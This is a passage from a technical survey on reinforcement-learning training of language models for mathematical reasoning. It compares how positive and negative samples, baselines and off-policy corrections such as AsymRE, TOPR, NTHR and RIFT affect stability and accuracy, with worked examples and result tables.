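Some of the apparent disagreements come from how many attempts the model was allowed. With one attempt, positive-only and negative-only training scored within two points of each other on all three benchmarks in the MATH experiment, which agrees with the science result. The large gap appears only with many attempts, which the science comparison did not report.

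The starting success rate explains why negative-only training failed on logic puzzles, and perhaps why RAFT did well on a small Llama model. It doesn't explain the failures on the distilled DeepSeek model, which was already strong. Old samples and long training more likely caused those, but nobody has varied them one at a time in these comparisons. The known group sizes, four and eight, are too similar to explain much of the difference in results. Repeating positive-only training with groups of 64 or more would test whether it loses pass@k mainly because it misses rare correct answers. If so, the loss should shrink.

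### Changing the balance during training

Most of the evidence favours training on both correct and incorrect answers, but their relative weight also matters. Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages of either correct or incorrect answers by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and left the others unchanged. The ratio between the two mattered more than their absolute size. More weight on correct answers made the training reward rise faster but reduced variety, and more weight on incorrect answers did the reverse. Validation results were best when correct answers had half the weight of incorrect ones.

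In a large group, doubling the negative advantages also has the same effect on the relative weights as raising the baseline from the success rate p to 2p/(1 + p). At a success rate of 63 percent, the baseline rises from 0.63 to 0.77, still below the 0.91 of Weighted-REINFORCE.

Tang and colleagues also tested Weighted-REINFORCE on their three models, where it scored 0.8 to 1.2 points higher than DAPO on average across five benchmarks. They reported each method's best checkpoint on those same benchmarks, which can inflate the scores of a method whose performance fluctuates, so gains of this size are tentative.

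A large negative weight may cause problems later in training. Tang and colleagues found that negative samples widen the gap between the token probabilities in the program that generates text and those in the program that trains the model, and that heavier negative weights widen it further. Their method, A3PO, therefore changes token weights over time. It first doubles the weight of the least probable tokens in correct answers and the most probable tokens in incorrect ones, the two groups whose updates raise entropy. The extra weight shrinks at every step and is gone after 200 steps.

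A3PO's average score was 3.3 to 4.6 points higher than DAPO's across the three models. On Qwen3-8B-Base, A3PO averaged 53.2 percent over three mathematics benchmarks. Keeping the extra weights constant gave 51.8 percent, and removing them gave 48.3 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing which tokens to emphasise, and the rest from phasing the emphasis out. Zhu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a simpler schedule with a short period of negative-only training followed by ordinary training with both signs.

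## Old samples: how the baseline changes the result of off-policy training

Training only on correct answers and training only on incorrect ones give the same average update when the samples come from the current model. When the samples come from an older or different model, the average updates differ, and the baseline affects the policy that training moves toward.

### Why the baseline no longer cancels

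A baseline leaves the average update unchanged because E[∇log π(y)] = 0, which holds when π itself produced the samples. If an older model μ produced them and the algorithm doesn't reweight them, the average score is

E_μ[∇log π(y)] = Σ μ(y) ∇log π(y) = −∇KL(μ‖π).

This direction moves π towards μ, just as supervised fine-tuning on μ's outputs would. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward therefore adds b∇KL(μ‖π) to the average update. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that a positive b pushes the policy away from the old model and a negative b pulls it closer. If each output has its own logit, the baseline changes logit j by ηb(π_j − μ_j) on average. This change is zero for the first update on a batch and grows as the policy moves.

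The importance weight π(y)/μ(y) restores the cancellation, but for a whole text this ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1 percent more probable, the text's ratio is about 21,000. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that with old samples, a few outputs with very large ratios can dominate the update. This is a reason to look for methods that work without the full ratio.

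When the samples come from an old model, the baseline can change the policy that training settles on. Suppose there are two possible outputs, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0.5, and the old model draws A 20 percent of the time and B 80 percent. With fresh samples from the current policy, the average update leads to A whatever the baseline. If the samples keep coming from the old model and there is no baseline, A contributes 0.2 · 1 = 0.2 and B contributes 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4, so the policy settles at one third A and two thirds B. A baseline of 0.4 changes the contributions to 0.2 · (1 − 0.4) = 0.12 and 0.8 · (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.08, so A ends with 60 percent of the probability. With any baseline from 0.5 to 1, A ends with all of it.

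### Asymmetric REINFORCE

A higher baseline only helped in that example, but with more outputs it can eliminate the best one. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this happens. Their method, AsymRE, follows the gradient of

J(π) = E_μ[(r(y) − V) log π(y)],

where r is the reward and V an adjustable baseline. It uses no importance weights. J is not the expected reward, so there is no reason to expect its maximum to be the best policy.

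Let V^μ be the expected reward of the sampling policy μ. With separate logits, the average update is

E[Δz_j] = η [μ_j (r_j − V) − (V^μ − V) π_j].

The first term is a constant push that depends only on the old samples, while the second depends on the current policy. If V is below V^μ, the second term lowers the logits of probable outputs, which keeps any one output from taking nearly all the probability. If V equals V^μ, the second term is zero. If V is above V^μ, it raises the logits of probable outputs, so the most probable output tends to become even more probable, which is the same squeezing effect, now in the average update.

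Arnal and colleagues prove that training converges in all three cases. For V < V^μ the limiting policy is

π*(y) = max(μ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ, 0) / (V^μ − V),

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. This limit doesn't depend on the starting policy. For V = V^μ, only the outputs with the largest μ(y)(r(y) − V) survive, and usually there is just one. For V > V^μ, the survivor can depend on where training started.

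Suppose A, B and C earn 1, 0.8 and 0, and the old model draws them with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Its expected reward is 0.58. Starting from the old model, training approaches these policies:

| Baseline V | A, best | B, good | C, bad | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
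| 0.58, equal to V^μ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

A has the highest reward, but the old model draws B six times as often as A, and with a high baseline the policy ends up producing only B. In the last row, the baseline is 0.9, so only A has a positive weight. In the bandit problems with fresh samples, a fixed baseline between the two best rewards guaranteed that the policy ended at the best arm. Here it still ends at B, because B was the most probable output at the start. If all outputs had started with equal probabilities, it would end at A.

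### Improvement over repeated rounds

In practice developers refresh the samples from time to time. Arnal and colleagues therefore analyse rounds in which each limiting policy becomes the next sampling policy. If V < V^μ, no round lowers the expected reward. Solving the formula for r(y) and averaging over the new policy gives

V^π* = V + (V^μ − V) Σ π*(y)²/μ(y) + τ Σ π*(y)/μ(y).

The first sum is at least 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and τ is never negative, so the new expected reward is at least V^μ.

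This guarantees that the model improves, but not that it reaches the best output. In the example, A keeps a nonzero probability after the first round only if V is below 0.4, well under the old model's expected reward of 0.58. With V = 0.4 or more, A never overtakes B. With a lower V, the odds of A against B grow by a factor of (1 − V)/(0.8 − V) in every round after the first. This factor shrinks as V falls, so a lower baseline reduces the risk of losing A but slows its growth. A overtakes B in round 8 with V = 0.3, in round 9 with V = 0 and in round 13 with V = −0.5.

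Arnal and colleagues checked this on a bandit with 100 arms, whose expected rewards they drew at random between 0 and 1. The sampling policy put about 63 percent of its probability on ten arms and had an expected reward of about 0.54. In a single round of training, the reward generally improved as the baseline V rose towards a value somewhat below 0.54, but no baseline raised it above about 0.89, although the best arm had an expected reward of 0.999. The trained policy still chose among many arms when V was just below 0.54, but chose only one once V reached 0.54.

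They then ran 40 rounds of 500 updates. Baselines below 0.54 improved the policy in every round, while those at or above it left the policy stuck on a suboptimal arm. Baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 also ended at a lower reward than baselines of 0.5 or less, because they eliminated good arms early. Someone choosing a baseline from the single-round results alone would have set it too high for repeated use.

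### Language models with samples up to 250 updates old

For language models, V^μ differs from prompt to prompt, so Arnal and colleagues estimate it with the group mean and add a shift δV. The critical value is then δV = 0 for every prompt. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. Each update used eight answers to each of 16 prompts, and they replaced the model that generated the answers only every 250 updates.

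Training accuracy on MATH tended to improve as δV rose towards 0, and test accuracy showed a weaker version of the same trend. At δV = 0 and above, both collapsed, and they collapsed sooner with higher baselines. With δV = 0 the collapse came only near the end of the run, so a shorter experiment could have missed it. To rule out chance as the cause, the larger Llama model was trained seven times with δV = 0 and seven times with δV = −0.1. All seven runs with δV = 0 collapsed, and training with δV = −0.1 was more stable.

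Arnal and colleagues suggest shifting the baseline by δV ≈ −0.1, or −0.05 if wrong answers earn 0 instead of −1. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gets both the sign and the size wrong when it describes their recommendation as raising the baseline by 0.01. With δV = −0.1, AsymRE learned faster than GRPO and reached higher test accuracy on the Llama and Qwen models, although Arnal and colleagues say a firm conclusion needs more testing.

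The theorem predicts the timing of the collapse better than its form. With separate logits and two reward levels, V = V^μ leads to a single correct answer for each prompt that the old model sometimes solves, so accuracy on those prompts should rise to 100 percent. Arnal and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to a loss of diversity, which harms a model that has to answer many different prompts, and entropy did fall faster with higher baselines. But their explanation depends on prompts sharing parameters, which the theorem doesn't cover.

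Lowering the baseline can reinforce wrong answers, which the averages don't show. If all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, the group mean is −1 and the baseline is −1.1, so every wrong answer gets a weight of +0.1. At a success rate of 5 percent, two thirds of groups contain only wrong answers. AsymRE's lower baseline adds a pull towards the old model, but it also brings back the small positive weights on bad outputs that caused the trouble in the three-output model.

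### Penalties that fade: Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

Le Roux and colleagues trace the collapse to the penalty on wrong answers. For rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, REINFORCE on old samples maximises

Σ_correct μ(y) log π(y) − Σ_wrong μ(y) log π(y).

The first sum is largest when π copies μ's correct answers. The second has no upper limit, because log π(y) can fall forever. With fresh samples, a wrong answer that has become improbable rarely appears in a batch, so the algorithm rarely pushes its probability down further. With old samples, it appears as often as before, and the algorithm pushes its probability down with full strength each time.

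A baseline can remove this problem only if it is no higher than the lowest reward, so that wrong answers don't get negative weights. AsymRE with δV = −0.1 still has an unbounded objective on prompts with both right and wrong answers, so refreshing the samples probably helps keep it stable.

*ASymPO* (2026) attributes instability in asynchronous training to a related imbalance. If the loss doesn't include a reference to the model that generated the answers, positive and negative advantages can contribute unequal amounts to it, even when the advantages in a group add up to zero.

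Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) keeps the negative weights and lets them fade. A correct answer always keeps its full weight. A wrong answer's weight is multiplied by the ratio π(y)/μ(y), with an upper limit of 1. The table shows the resulting weights for answers that have become ten times less likely or five times more likely since the old model produced them:

| Method | Correct, ratio 0.1 | Correct, ratio 5 | Wrong, ratio 0.1 | Wrong, ratio 5 |
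|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| REINFORCE without reweighting | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Full importance weights | +0.1 | +5 | −0.1 | −5 |
| Importance weights capped at 1 | +0.1 | +1 | −0.1 | −1 |
| TOPR | +1 | +1 | −0.1 | −1 |

Correct and wrong answers need different treatment. The model should learn an improbable correct answer, and an importance weight of 0.1 would make it do so ten times more slowly. If a wrong answer is already improbable, there is no need to lower its probability further. Capping the ratio at 1 prevents a few wrong answers with huge ratios from dominating the update. Le Roux and colleagues prove that TOPR's objective has an upper bound, and that this bound would disappear if the ratio for wrong answers had any minimum above zero.

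Negative samples also reduce how much unsampled outputs change. If a batch contains one correct and one wrong answer with weights near +1 and −1, the mean weight is close to zero, so the logits of unsampled outputs barely move.

### Results on GSM8K and MATH

Le Roux and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on answers it had generated before training began, with 16 answers to each GSM8K problem and 32 to each MATH problem. They made a single pass over the answers without refreshing them and used no KL penalty or baseline. On GSM8K the methods behaved as follows:

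- REINFORCE without reweighting improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its output was degenerate.
- PPO stopped improving, because clipping removed the gradient of most samples once the policy had moved.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, did better but ended well below TOPR.
- TOPR improved throughout and was the only one of the four to greatly reduce answers in an invalid format.

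Training TOPR on the correct answers alone was stable but gave lower accuracy than training on the wrong answers as well. The wrong answers helped most on problems that the model otherwise solved rarely or never. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the starting model's single-answer accuracy.

Plain REINFORCE collapsed even though about 67 percent of the answers in the standard training set were correct, which put the mean reward at about 0.34, above the implicit baseline of 0. But the threshold applies to each prompt separately, and a baseline of 0 was too high for every problem that the model solved less than half the time. The experiment can't show whether those problems caused the collapse or whether the unlimited penalty would have caused it anyway.

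Fading the penalty mattered more than capping it. In the standard setting, full importance weights performed as well as TOPR, although the gradients grew steadily and only a limit on their size contained them. When 60 percent of the training answers were wrong and the limit was 100 times looser, training with full importance weights raised the share of badly formed answers from 12 to 31 percent, while TOPR still improved on the starting model.

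TOPR also improved a model that judges whether a proposed solution to a MATH problem is correct. Training raised the judge's accuracy from 32.6 to 70.9 percent and cut unreadable verdicts from 34.2 to 0.9 percent. Using the judge's verdicts to weight a vote among 32 solutions gave the right answer 61.5 percent of the time, compared with 55.5 percent for a plain majority vote.

### The effective share of correct answers

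Adding a baseline c to TOPR gives a correct answer a weight of 1 − c and a wrong answer a starting weight of −(1 + c). If a share p of the training answers is correct, correct answers account for

p̃ = p(1 − c) / (1 + (1 − 2p)c)

of the total weight.

Le Roux and colleagues built two GSM8K training sets of 50,000 answers, with 10 and 50 percent correct, and varied the baseline for each. In both sets, accuracy was highest when the effective share of correct answers was about 10 to 20 percent, and it dropped markedly above 50 percent. The best share on MATH was similar. Setting the share through sampling worked slightly but consistently better than setting it through the baseline.

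They used this in a sampling rule for repeated rounds. For each problem they drew 64 answers, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the training set with randomly chosen wrong ones. On GSM8K, the rule raised single-answer accuracy to 79.6 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for uniform sampling. The rule was less effective in the early rounds on MATH, where correct answers were scarce.

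When correct answers had a small effective share, TOPR did better than importance weights capped at 1 for both positive and negative examples. Many negative examples can also lower the probability of correct answers, and TOPR keeps raising it at full strength. The capped weights gave the best single result, but by a small margin.

### Baselines above or below the mean

The recommendations of the two groups look contradictory. If the baseline equals the mean reward, 2p − 1, the effective share is 50 percent whatever p is. Arnal and colleagues want a baseline slightly below the mean, which puts the share above 50 percent. The best share for TOPR requires a baseline far above the mean:

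| Correct answers | Mean reward | AsymRE baseline | Effective share | Best TOPR baseline | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | −0.9 | 68% | −0.38 to 0 | 20% to 10% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.1 | 55% | +0.6 to +0.8 | 20% to 10% |

The conflict comes mostly from how the two methods treat a wrong answer after training has made it rare. TOPR reduces the answer's weight as its probability falls, so a heavy initial penalty does limited damage. AsymRE keeps penalising it at the same rate until the next refresh, so its initial penalty has to be small. A baseline far above the mean would put AsymRE in the range where it collapses.

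AsymRE also sets its baseline by adjusting each prompt's mean reward, while TOPR uses one constant for the whole training set. Raising that constant shifts weight from easy problems, which have mostly correct answers, to hard ones. Le Roux and colleagues noticed that accuracy seemed to follow this shift, so part of the gain at 10 to 20 percent may come from the emphasis on hard problems. Neither group tested the other's method, and nobody has shown that the best share for TOPR stays the same when each prompt has its own baseline.

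### When the group mean remains correct

With a KL penalty in the reward, the plain group mean can be the right baseline even for old samples. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that an update leaves the optimal policy unchanged, once training has reached it, only if it uses either importance ratios for whole texts or a KL penalty combined with one particular baseline.

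An example with two outputs shows why. Suppose A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, the starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the penalty is log(π(y)/π₀(y)). The optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.731. After the penalty, A's reward is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, and B's is 0 + 0.62 = 0.62. All outputs have the same penalised reward at the optimum, so subtracting the group mean makes every weight zero, no matter which model produced the samples. The weights in GDC++ are also zero when the policy matches the target.

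Cao and colleagues then lower this baseline slightly, as in AsymRE. This adds supervised training on the old model's outputs, an effect of AsymRE's shift that *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also identifies. In Cao and colleagues' analysis, the lower baseline protects against overestimating outputs that the old samples hardly cover. Their guarantee then only requires the samples to cover the policy that the result is compared against, whereas with the plain group mean the samples must cover every policy the model could learn. The right shift shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so a fixed −0.1 may be too cautious with a lot of data. These results concern the best solution to the training objective and don't show that ordinary training finds it.

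### Reused batches and asynchronous generation

The exact baseline matters little for a few updates on one batch. Suppose there are two outputs, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the old model samples each half the time. If the current policy gives the better output a probability of 0.52, lowering the baseline from 0.5 to 0.4 changes the average update to that output's logit by less than 1 percent. If the probability has risen to 0.9, the same change in baseline changes the update by 16 percent. The group mean is therefore a reasonable choice for one to four updates per batch, especially with clipping.

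Constant baselines far from the mean are riskier. Negative-only training uses a baseline above V^μ on every prompt the model sometimes fails, which may have contributed to the garbled text Tang and colleagues saw. Positive-only training has no negative weights, so its objective stays bounded on old samples.

Asynchronous systems generate text and train at the same time. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) explains that their samples become outdated even without reuse, because the model keeps changing while each answer is being written and while that answer waits to be used for training. In *GAC* (2026), GRPO's training reward fell further behind as the delay grew from 8 to 32 steps, and training collapsed at 32. With a delay of 16 steps, a method that controls the alignment of gradients reached 53.7 percent on Qwen3-8B, close to the 53.8 percent from fresh samples, so changing the baseline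 is not the only remedy.

A mismatch in token probabilities between generation and training can also be harmful. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) created one by generating answers at lower numerical precision than it used for training. GRPO's reward on Qwen3-8B-Base peaked at 0.54 at step 16 and was below 0.1 from step 27, although no sample was out of date. A smaller model showed no such decline. The researchers ran each configuration only once.

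A test of AsymRE in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) gives some support for a lower baseline, but the gains were uneven:

| Benchmark | GRPO | AsymRE |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| MATH500 | 70.2% | 79.2% |
| Olympiad | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| Minerva | 29.0% | 34.9% |
| AMC23 | 63.3% | 58.8% |
| AIME24 | 23.1% | 22.0% |
| AIME25 | 18.5% | 14.2% |
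| Average | 46.4% | 48.4% |

AsymRE did better on the four larger benchmarks and worse on the three competition sets, which have only 30 or 40 problems each. The worse results could be noise. They could also mean that staying close to the old model helps on problems that model already solves fairly often but hurts on the hardest ones.

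## When negative gradients harm correct answers or destabilise training

Training on old samples can collapse because the algorithm keeps penalising wrong answers that the model has almost stopped producing. Negative weights can also harm correct answers when the samples are fresh, because a wrong solution often shares most of its text with a correct one. Because the causes differ, a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

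### Correct answers that hardly gain

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured the damage from shared text. They tested Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on MATH problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME problems. Each model wrote eight answers to each question, and the researchers kept only the questions with both correct and wrong answers. They made a single GRPO update on one question, recorded the average change in log-probability of its sampled correct answers, and reset the model before the next question. They repeated the test with every negative advantage set to zero.

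GRPO made many correct answers only slightly more likely, and on the DeepSeek model it made a considerable share of them less likely. Without the negative advantages, the increases in likelihood were much larger, and several times as large for many of the worst-affected questions. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, the correct answers to some questions gained more likelihood with the negative advantages than without them.

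Deng and colleagues call the effect lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs for a correct answer y to a prompt x if training has improved its objective and yet

log π_after(y|x) < log π_before(y|x) + ε,

where ε is zero or a small positive number. With ε = 0 the definition covers only answers that became less likely, and a positive ε adds those that barely gained.

In preference training, several groups found in 2024 that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer as well as the rejected one, which Razin and colleagues called likelihood displacement. This can happen because DPO rewards a growing gap between the two log-probabilities. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 3, the gap grows by 2 and the loss improves. One proposed remedy was to discard the pairs that cause the problem, which wastes data. Another was to train on both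 answers before starting DPO, so that the rejected answer is no longer so unlikely. GRPO already samples its answers from the current model, but Deng and colleagues found displacement there too.

### When a small gain is harmless

Penalising a wrong answer can reduce a correct answer's gain when the two share text. Suppose a correct and a wrong answer have ten tokens each and differ only in the last. At every position the model chooses between two tokens with probability 0.5 each, and each position has its own logits. With the group mean as baseline, the correct answer has a weight of +0.5 and the wrong answer has a weight of −0.5. At a step size of 1, the positive weight alone would raise the correct answer's log-probability by 0.125 at each token, or 1.25 in total. Adding the negative weight cancels the gain on the nine shared tokens and doubles it on the last, so the total gain is only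 0.25.

A correct answer can also lose probability. Suppose one correct and one wrong answer in a group of four share a long opening, and the other two answers are correct but start differently. The mean reward is 0.75, so each correct answer gets +0.25 and the wrong one gets −0.75. The shared opening gets a net weight of −0.5, which lowers the correct answer's probability more than the +0.25 on its ending raises it.

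Neither outcome is necessarily a mistake. In the first group, the opening succeeded as often as the group average, so the group gives no reason to favour it. In the second, it succeeded half the time, while the group as a whole succeeded three times out of four. With fresh samples, the average update still raises the expected reward on the prompt. Positive-only training makes everything in a sampled correct answer more likely, including incidental wording. It raised the likelihood of sampled correct answers more than GRPO did, but accuracy improved less. In a full training run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it averaged 39.8 percent over five benchmarks, compared with 41.1 percent for GRPO.

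Penalising wrong answers is more likely to do harm when a small group of samples gives a misleading estimate of how good an opening is, or when the penalty spreads through shared parameters to correct text elsewhere. Deng and colleagues examined the wrong answers to the questions with the smallest gains. Some were correct until near the end, and others had the right result in the wrong format.

### Finding the tokens responsible

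To find the tokens that cause the most damage, Deng and colleagues use the structure of the last layer. The model computes its logits by multiplying a feature vector h by a matrix. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to that matrix is the token's prediction error times h, where the error is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others, minus the predicted probabilities. How much a penalty on token k′ in a wrong answer affects token k in a correct one therefore depends on the similarity α of the two errors and on the similarity of the two feature vectors. Summed over every token of every correct answer in the group, this gives the score

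s(k′) = Σ_i Σ_k α_{k,k′} ⟨h_{i,k}, h_{k′}⟩.

Penalising a token with a high score lowers the probability of correct answers most. The derivation assumes that training can set the feature vectors freely, and it ignores clipping.

Deng and colleagues tested the idea by ranking the questions by a combined score and comparing that ranking with the measured gains. The top ten included five of the ten questions with the smallest gains for the DeepSeek model and six for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with about two expected by chance.

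Their remedy, NTHR (negative token hidden reward), reduces or removes the penalty on tokens whose score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they score the tokens of the correct answers in the same way, average the scores within each answer and take the lowest average. In one example, the task was to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong answer left out one prime, and its high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", words that a correct solution also needs. Removing the penalty from the selected tokens raised the gain of the correct answers throughout, while removing it from an equal number of random tokens helped only a little.

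In the ten-token example, not penalising the nine shared tokens would raise the correct answer by 1.375, more than either GRPO or positive-only training would. But the update would then reward an opening whenever it leads to a correct answer without penalising it when it fails, so the model would learn less about which openings work.

The measured effect on accuracy is uncertain. The table gives average accuracy over all five benchmarks and over the three larger ones (MATH500, Minerva and Olympiad):

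| Model | GRPO, all five | NTHR, all five | GRPO, three larger | NTHR, three larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.7% | 12.7% | 17.0% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.0% | 28.5% | 33.0% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1% | 41.9% | 45.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training set | 37.8% | 39.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9% | 36.3% | 42.6% | 41.3% |

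NTHR leads in every row when the average includes the small AIME and AMC sets. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the gain comes mostly from solving five more AMC problems, while accuracy on MATH500 and Olympiad falls. Without the two small sets, NTHR is ahead by less than a point in three rows and behind in two. It clearly changes the likelihoods, but these results don't establish that it makes models more accurate.

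### A loss without a lower limit

Instability has a different source, a loss term with no lower bound, which Le Roux and colleagues blamed for the collapse on old samples. A sample y with weight w adds −w log π(y) to the loss. If w is negative, this term equals |w| log π(y), which falls without limit as π(y) approaches zero.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, also point out that the derivative of this term with respect to the probability, |w|/π, grows without limit, and they warn of numerical overflow. But training adjusts logits, not probabilities. The derivative of a softmax probability with respect to its own logit is π(1 − π), so the chain rule gives

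(|w|/π) · π(1 − π) = |w|(1 − π).

The factor 1/π cancels, and the gradient with respect to the logit never exceeds |w|. The table shows both derivatives for w = −1. The last column is for RIFT's alternative penalty, |w|π:

| Probability of the penalised output | Loss term, log π | Derivative by probability | Derivative by logit | Derivative by logit, linear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.7 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
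| 0.01 | −4.6 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.000001 | −13.8 | 1,000,000 | about 1 | 0.000001 |

A single penalised sample therefore can't cause an infinite gradient in the logits. But the gradient doesn't shrink as the sample becomes less likely. It is twice as large at a probability of one in a million as at 0.5, and if training keeps penalising the same sample, its logit keeps falling at a nearly constant rate. The network can produce ever more extreme logits only by changing weights and features that other texts also use.

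PPO and GRPO don't have this unbounded loss because their objective uses the ratio of the output's current probability to its probability at sampling, rather than the logarithm of its current probability. The loss term for a wrong answer can't fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks with the ratio. The problem mainly affects REINFORCE on reused samples and supervised training with negative weights.

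### The squeezing effect

Penalising one output indefinitely also shifts probability towards likely outputs. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland analysed this shift, called the squeezing effect, in 2024. The effect is strongest when the penalised output is already unlikely.

Suppose three outputs have probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the third gets a weight of −1. With a step size of 1, the update lowers the third output's logit by 0.99 and raises each of the other two by its own probability, 0.70 and 0.29. The new probabilities are 0.783, 0.215 and 0.002. The first output gains 0.083, and nine tenths of that comes from the second output, which wasn't penalised, because the third had only 0.01 to lose. If the second output is the correct answer, penalising an unlikely mistake makes the model worse. Four more penalties on the third output would reduce the second output's probability to about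 0.01.

Repeated penalties on one unlikely output come mainly from training on old samples. With fresh samples, penalties on many different unlikely outputs can still have this effect together, because each one shifts probability towards the same most likely output. If all samples are weighted equally, penalties on the most likely output itself offset this shift on average.

### Experiments with signed weights

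RIFT addresses the unbounded loss. It trains on a fixed set of answers the model generated beforehand, with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −0.2 for wrong ones. Correct answers keep the usual log-probability term. For wrong answers, Liu and colleagues replace log π with its linear approximation around π = 1, which gives the penalty |w|π in the table. This penalty lies between 0 and |w|, and its effect on the logit fades as the output becomes unlikely, much as in TOPR.

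Any whole solution is extremely unlikely. For example, 500 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 10⁻²³, so a linear penalty on that probability would have practically no effect. The stated loss uses the probability of the whole answer, but Liu and colleagues explain the penalty in terms of single tokens, where it can still have an effect.

Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, RIFT scored higher than rejection sampling fine-tuning, which uses only the correct answers, in all seven combinations of model and training set. The gain was largest for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on MATH, which scored 37.0 percent with RIFT and 25.6 percent with rejection sampling. In the other six combinations, the gain was 1.8 to 6.1 points. However, the rejection sampling runs used five times RIFT's learning rate, which confounds the comparison. One of those runs lowered the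 DeepSeek model's accuracy from 43.0 to 37.9 percent, possibly because of the higher learning rate. A reported 19.1-point gain in pass@8 is probably an error, because the comparison row exactly repeats another model's single-answer scores.

Liu and colleagues don't report a run with the original, unbounded loss either. Their results show that a bounded penalty can work on old samples, but not that training would have collapsed with the unbounded one.

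Wa, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested signed weights in *Elite-Weighted Supervised Fine-Tuning for Goal-Directed Molecular Optimization*. They trained three generators of candidate drug molecules to match the three-dimensional shape of a known drug. A genetic search proposed molecules, a program scored them, and the generator trained on the scored molecules with its ordinary pretraining loss. The signed weights were the scores minus their mean, divided by their standard deviation. The positive weights were the same, but with negative values set to zero. The simplest version gave equal weight to the best molecules found so far.

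The table shows the average change in similarity score compared with each generator's usual optimiser:

| Generator | Best molecules, equal weights | Positive weights | Signed weights | Search without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-GPT | +0.119 | +0.088 | +0.088 | +0.086 |
| GenMol | +0.016 | +0.010 | +0.012 | 0.000 |
| InVirtuoGen | +0.076 | +0.049 | +0.003 | +0.032 |

With signed weights, the recorded training loss fell below zero and kept falling, as the theory predicts. On InVirtuoGen, signed training was worse than no training. But on the other two generators it did as well as training with positive weights, so a loss without a lower limit doesn't always hurt results within one run.

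The generators also differed in which molecules they trained on. For the signed and positive weights, SAFE-GPT and GenMol used each new batch in full, while InVirtuoGen used a store of the best molecules found so far. The mean of that store is high, so signed weights penalised molecules that were among the best found but fell below that mean. A molecule could also stay in the store and be penalised repeatedly. RePULSe had the opposite problem, because its mean was taken over bad outputs and so rewarded some of them. Wa and colleagues attribute InVirtuoGen's poor result partly to the unbounded loss, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of using the store's mean as the baseline.

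### Rare failures in fresh batches

Rare wrong actions can distort even a fresh and bounded update. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, considers a policy that already gives the correct action a high probability. Sampling that action hardly changes the logits, because its score vector is nearly zero. A rare wrong action has a score vector of length about 1.4, and most of its push is on an action the policy already avoids. In a small batch, one such sample can dominate the direction of the update.

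Osband multiplies each sample's contribution by a gate,

σ(−A log π(y)),

where A is the advantage and σ the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. For an action with probability 0.001, the gate is 0.03 if the advantage is −0.5 and 0.97 if it is +0.5. For an action with probability 0.9, it is close to one half either way. Rare successes thus keep almost their full weight, while rare failures lose almost all of it.

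Osband proves that in a bandit with one correct action and equally likely wrong ones, the gate leaves the direction of the average update unchanged and reduces the noise around it. With 100 actions and a 90 percent chance of choosing the correct one, the gate removes about 99 percent of the average misalignment with the true gradient. The benefit disappears as the batch grows.

When a batch covers many prompts, the gate also shifts weight towards the hard ones, as MaxRL does, whereas the ordinary update gives more weight to prompts that the policy already solves. This effect remains in large batches. Osband trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for the right digit. With many samples per image, the gated version made fewer errors than the exact policy gradient did with any of the baselines tested. One of these was a baseline of 0, under which no weight is negative,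 so much of the gain must come from the emphasis on hard prompts.

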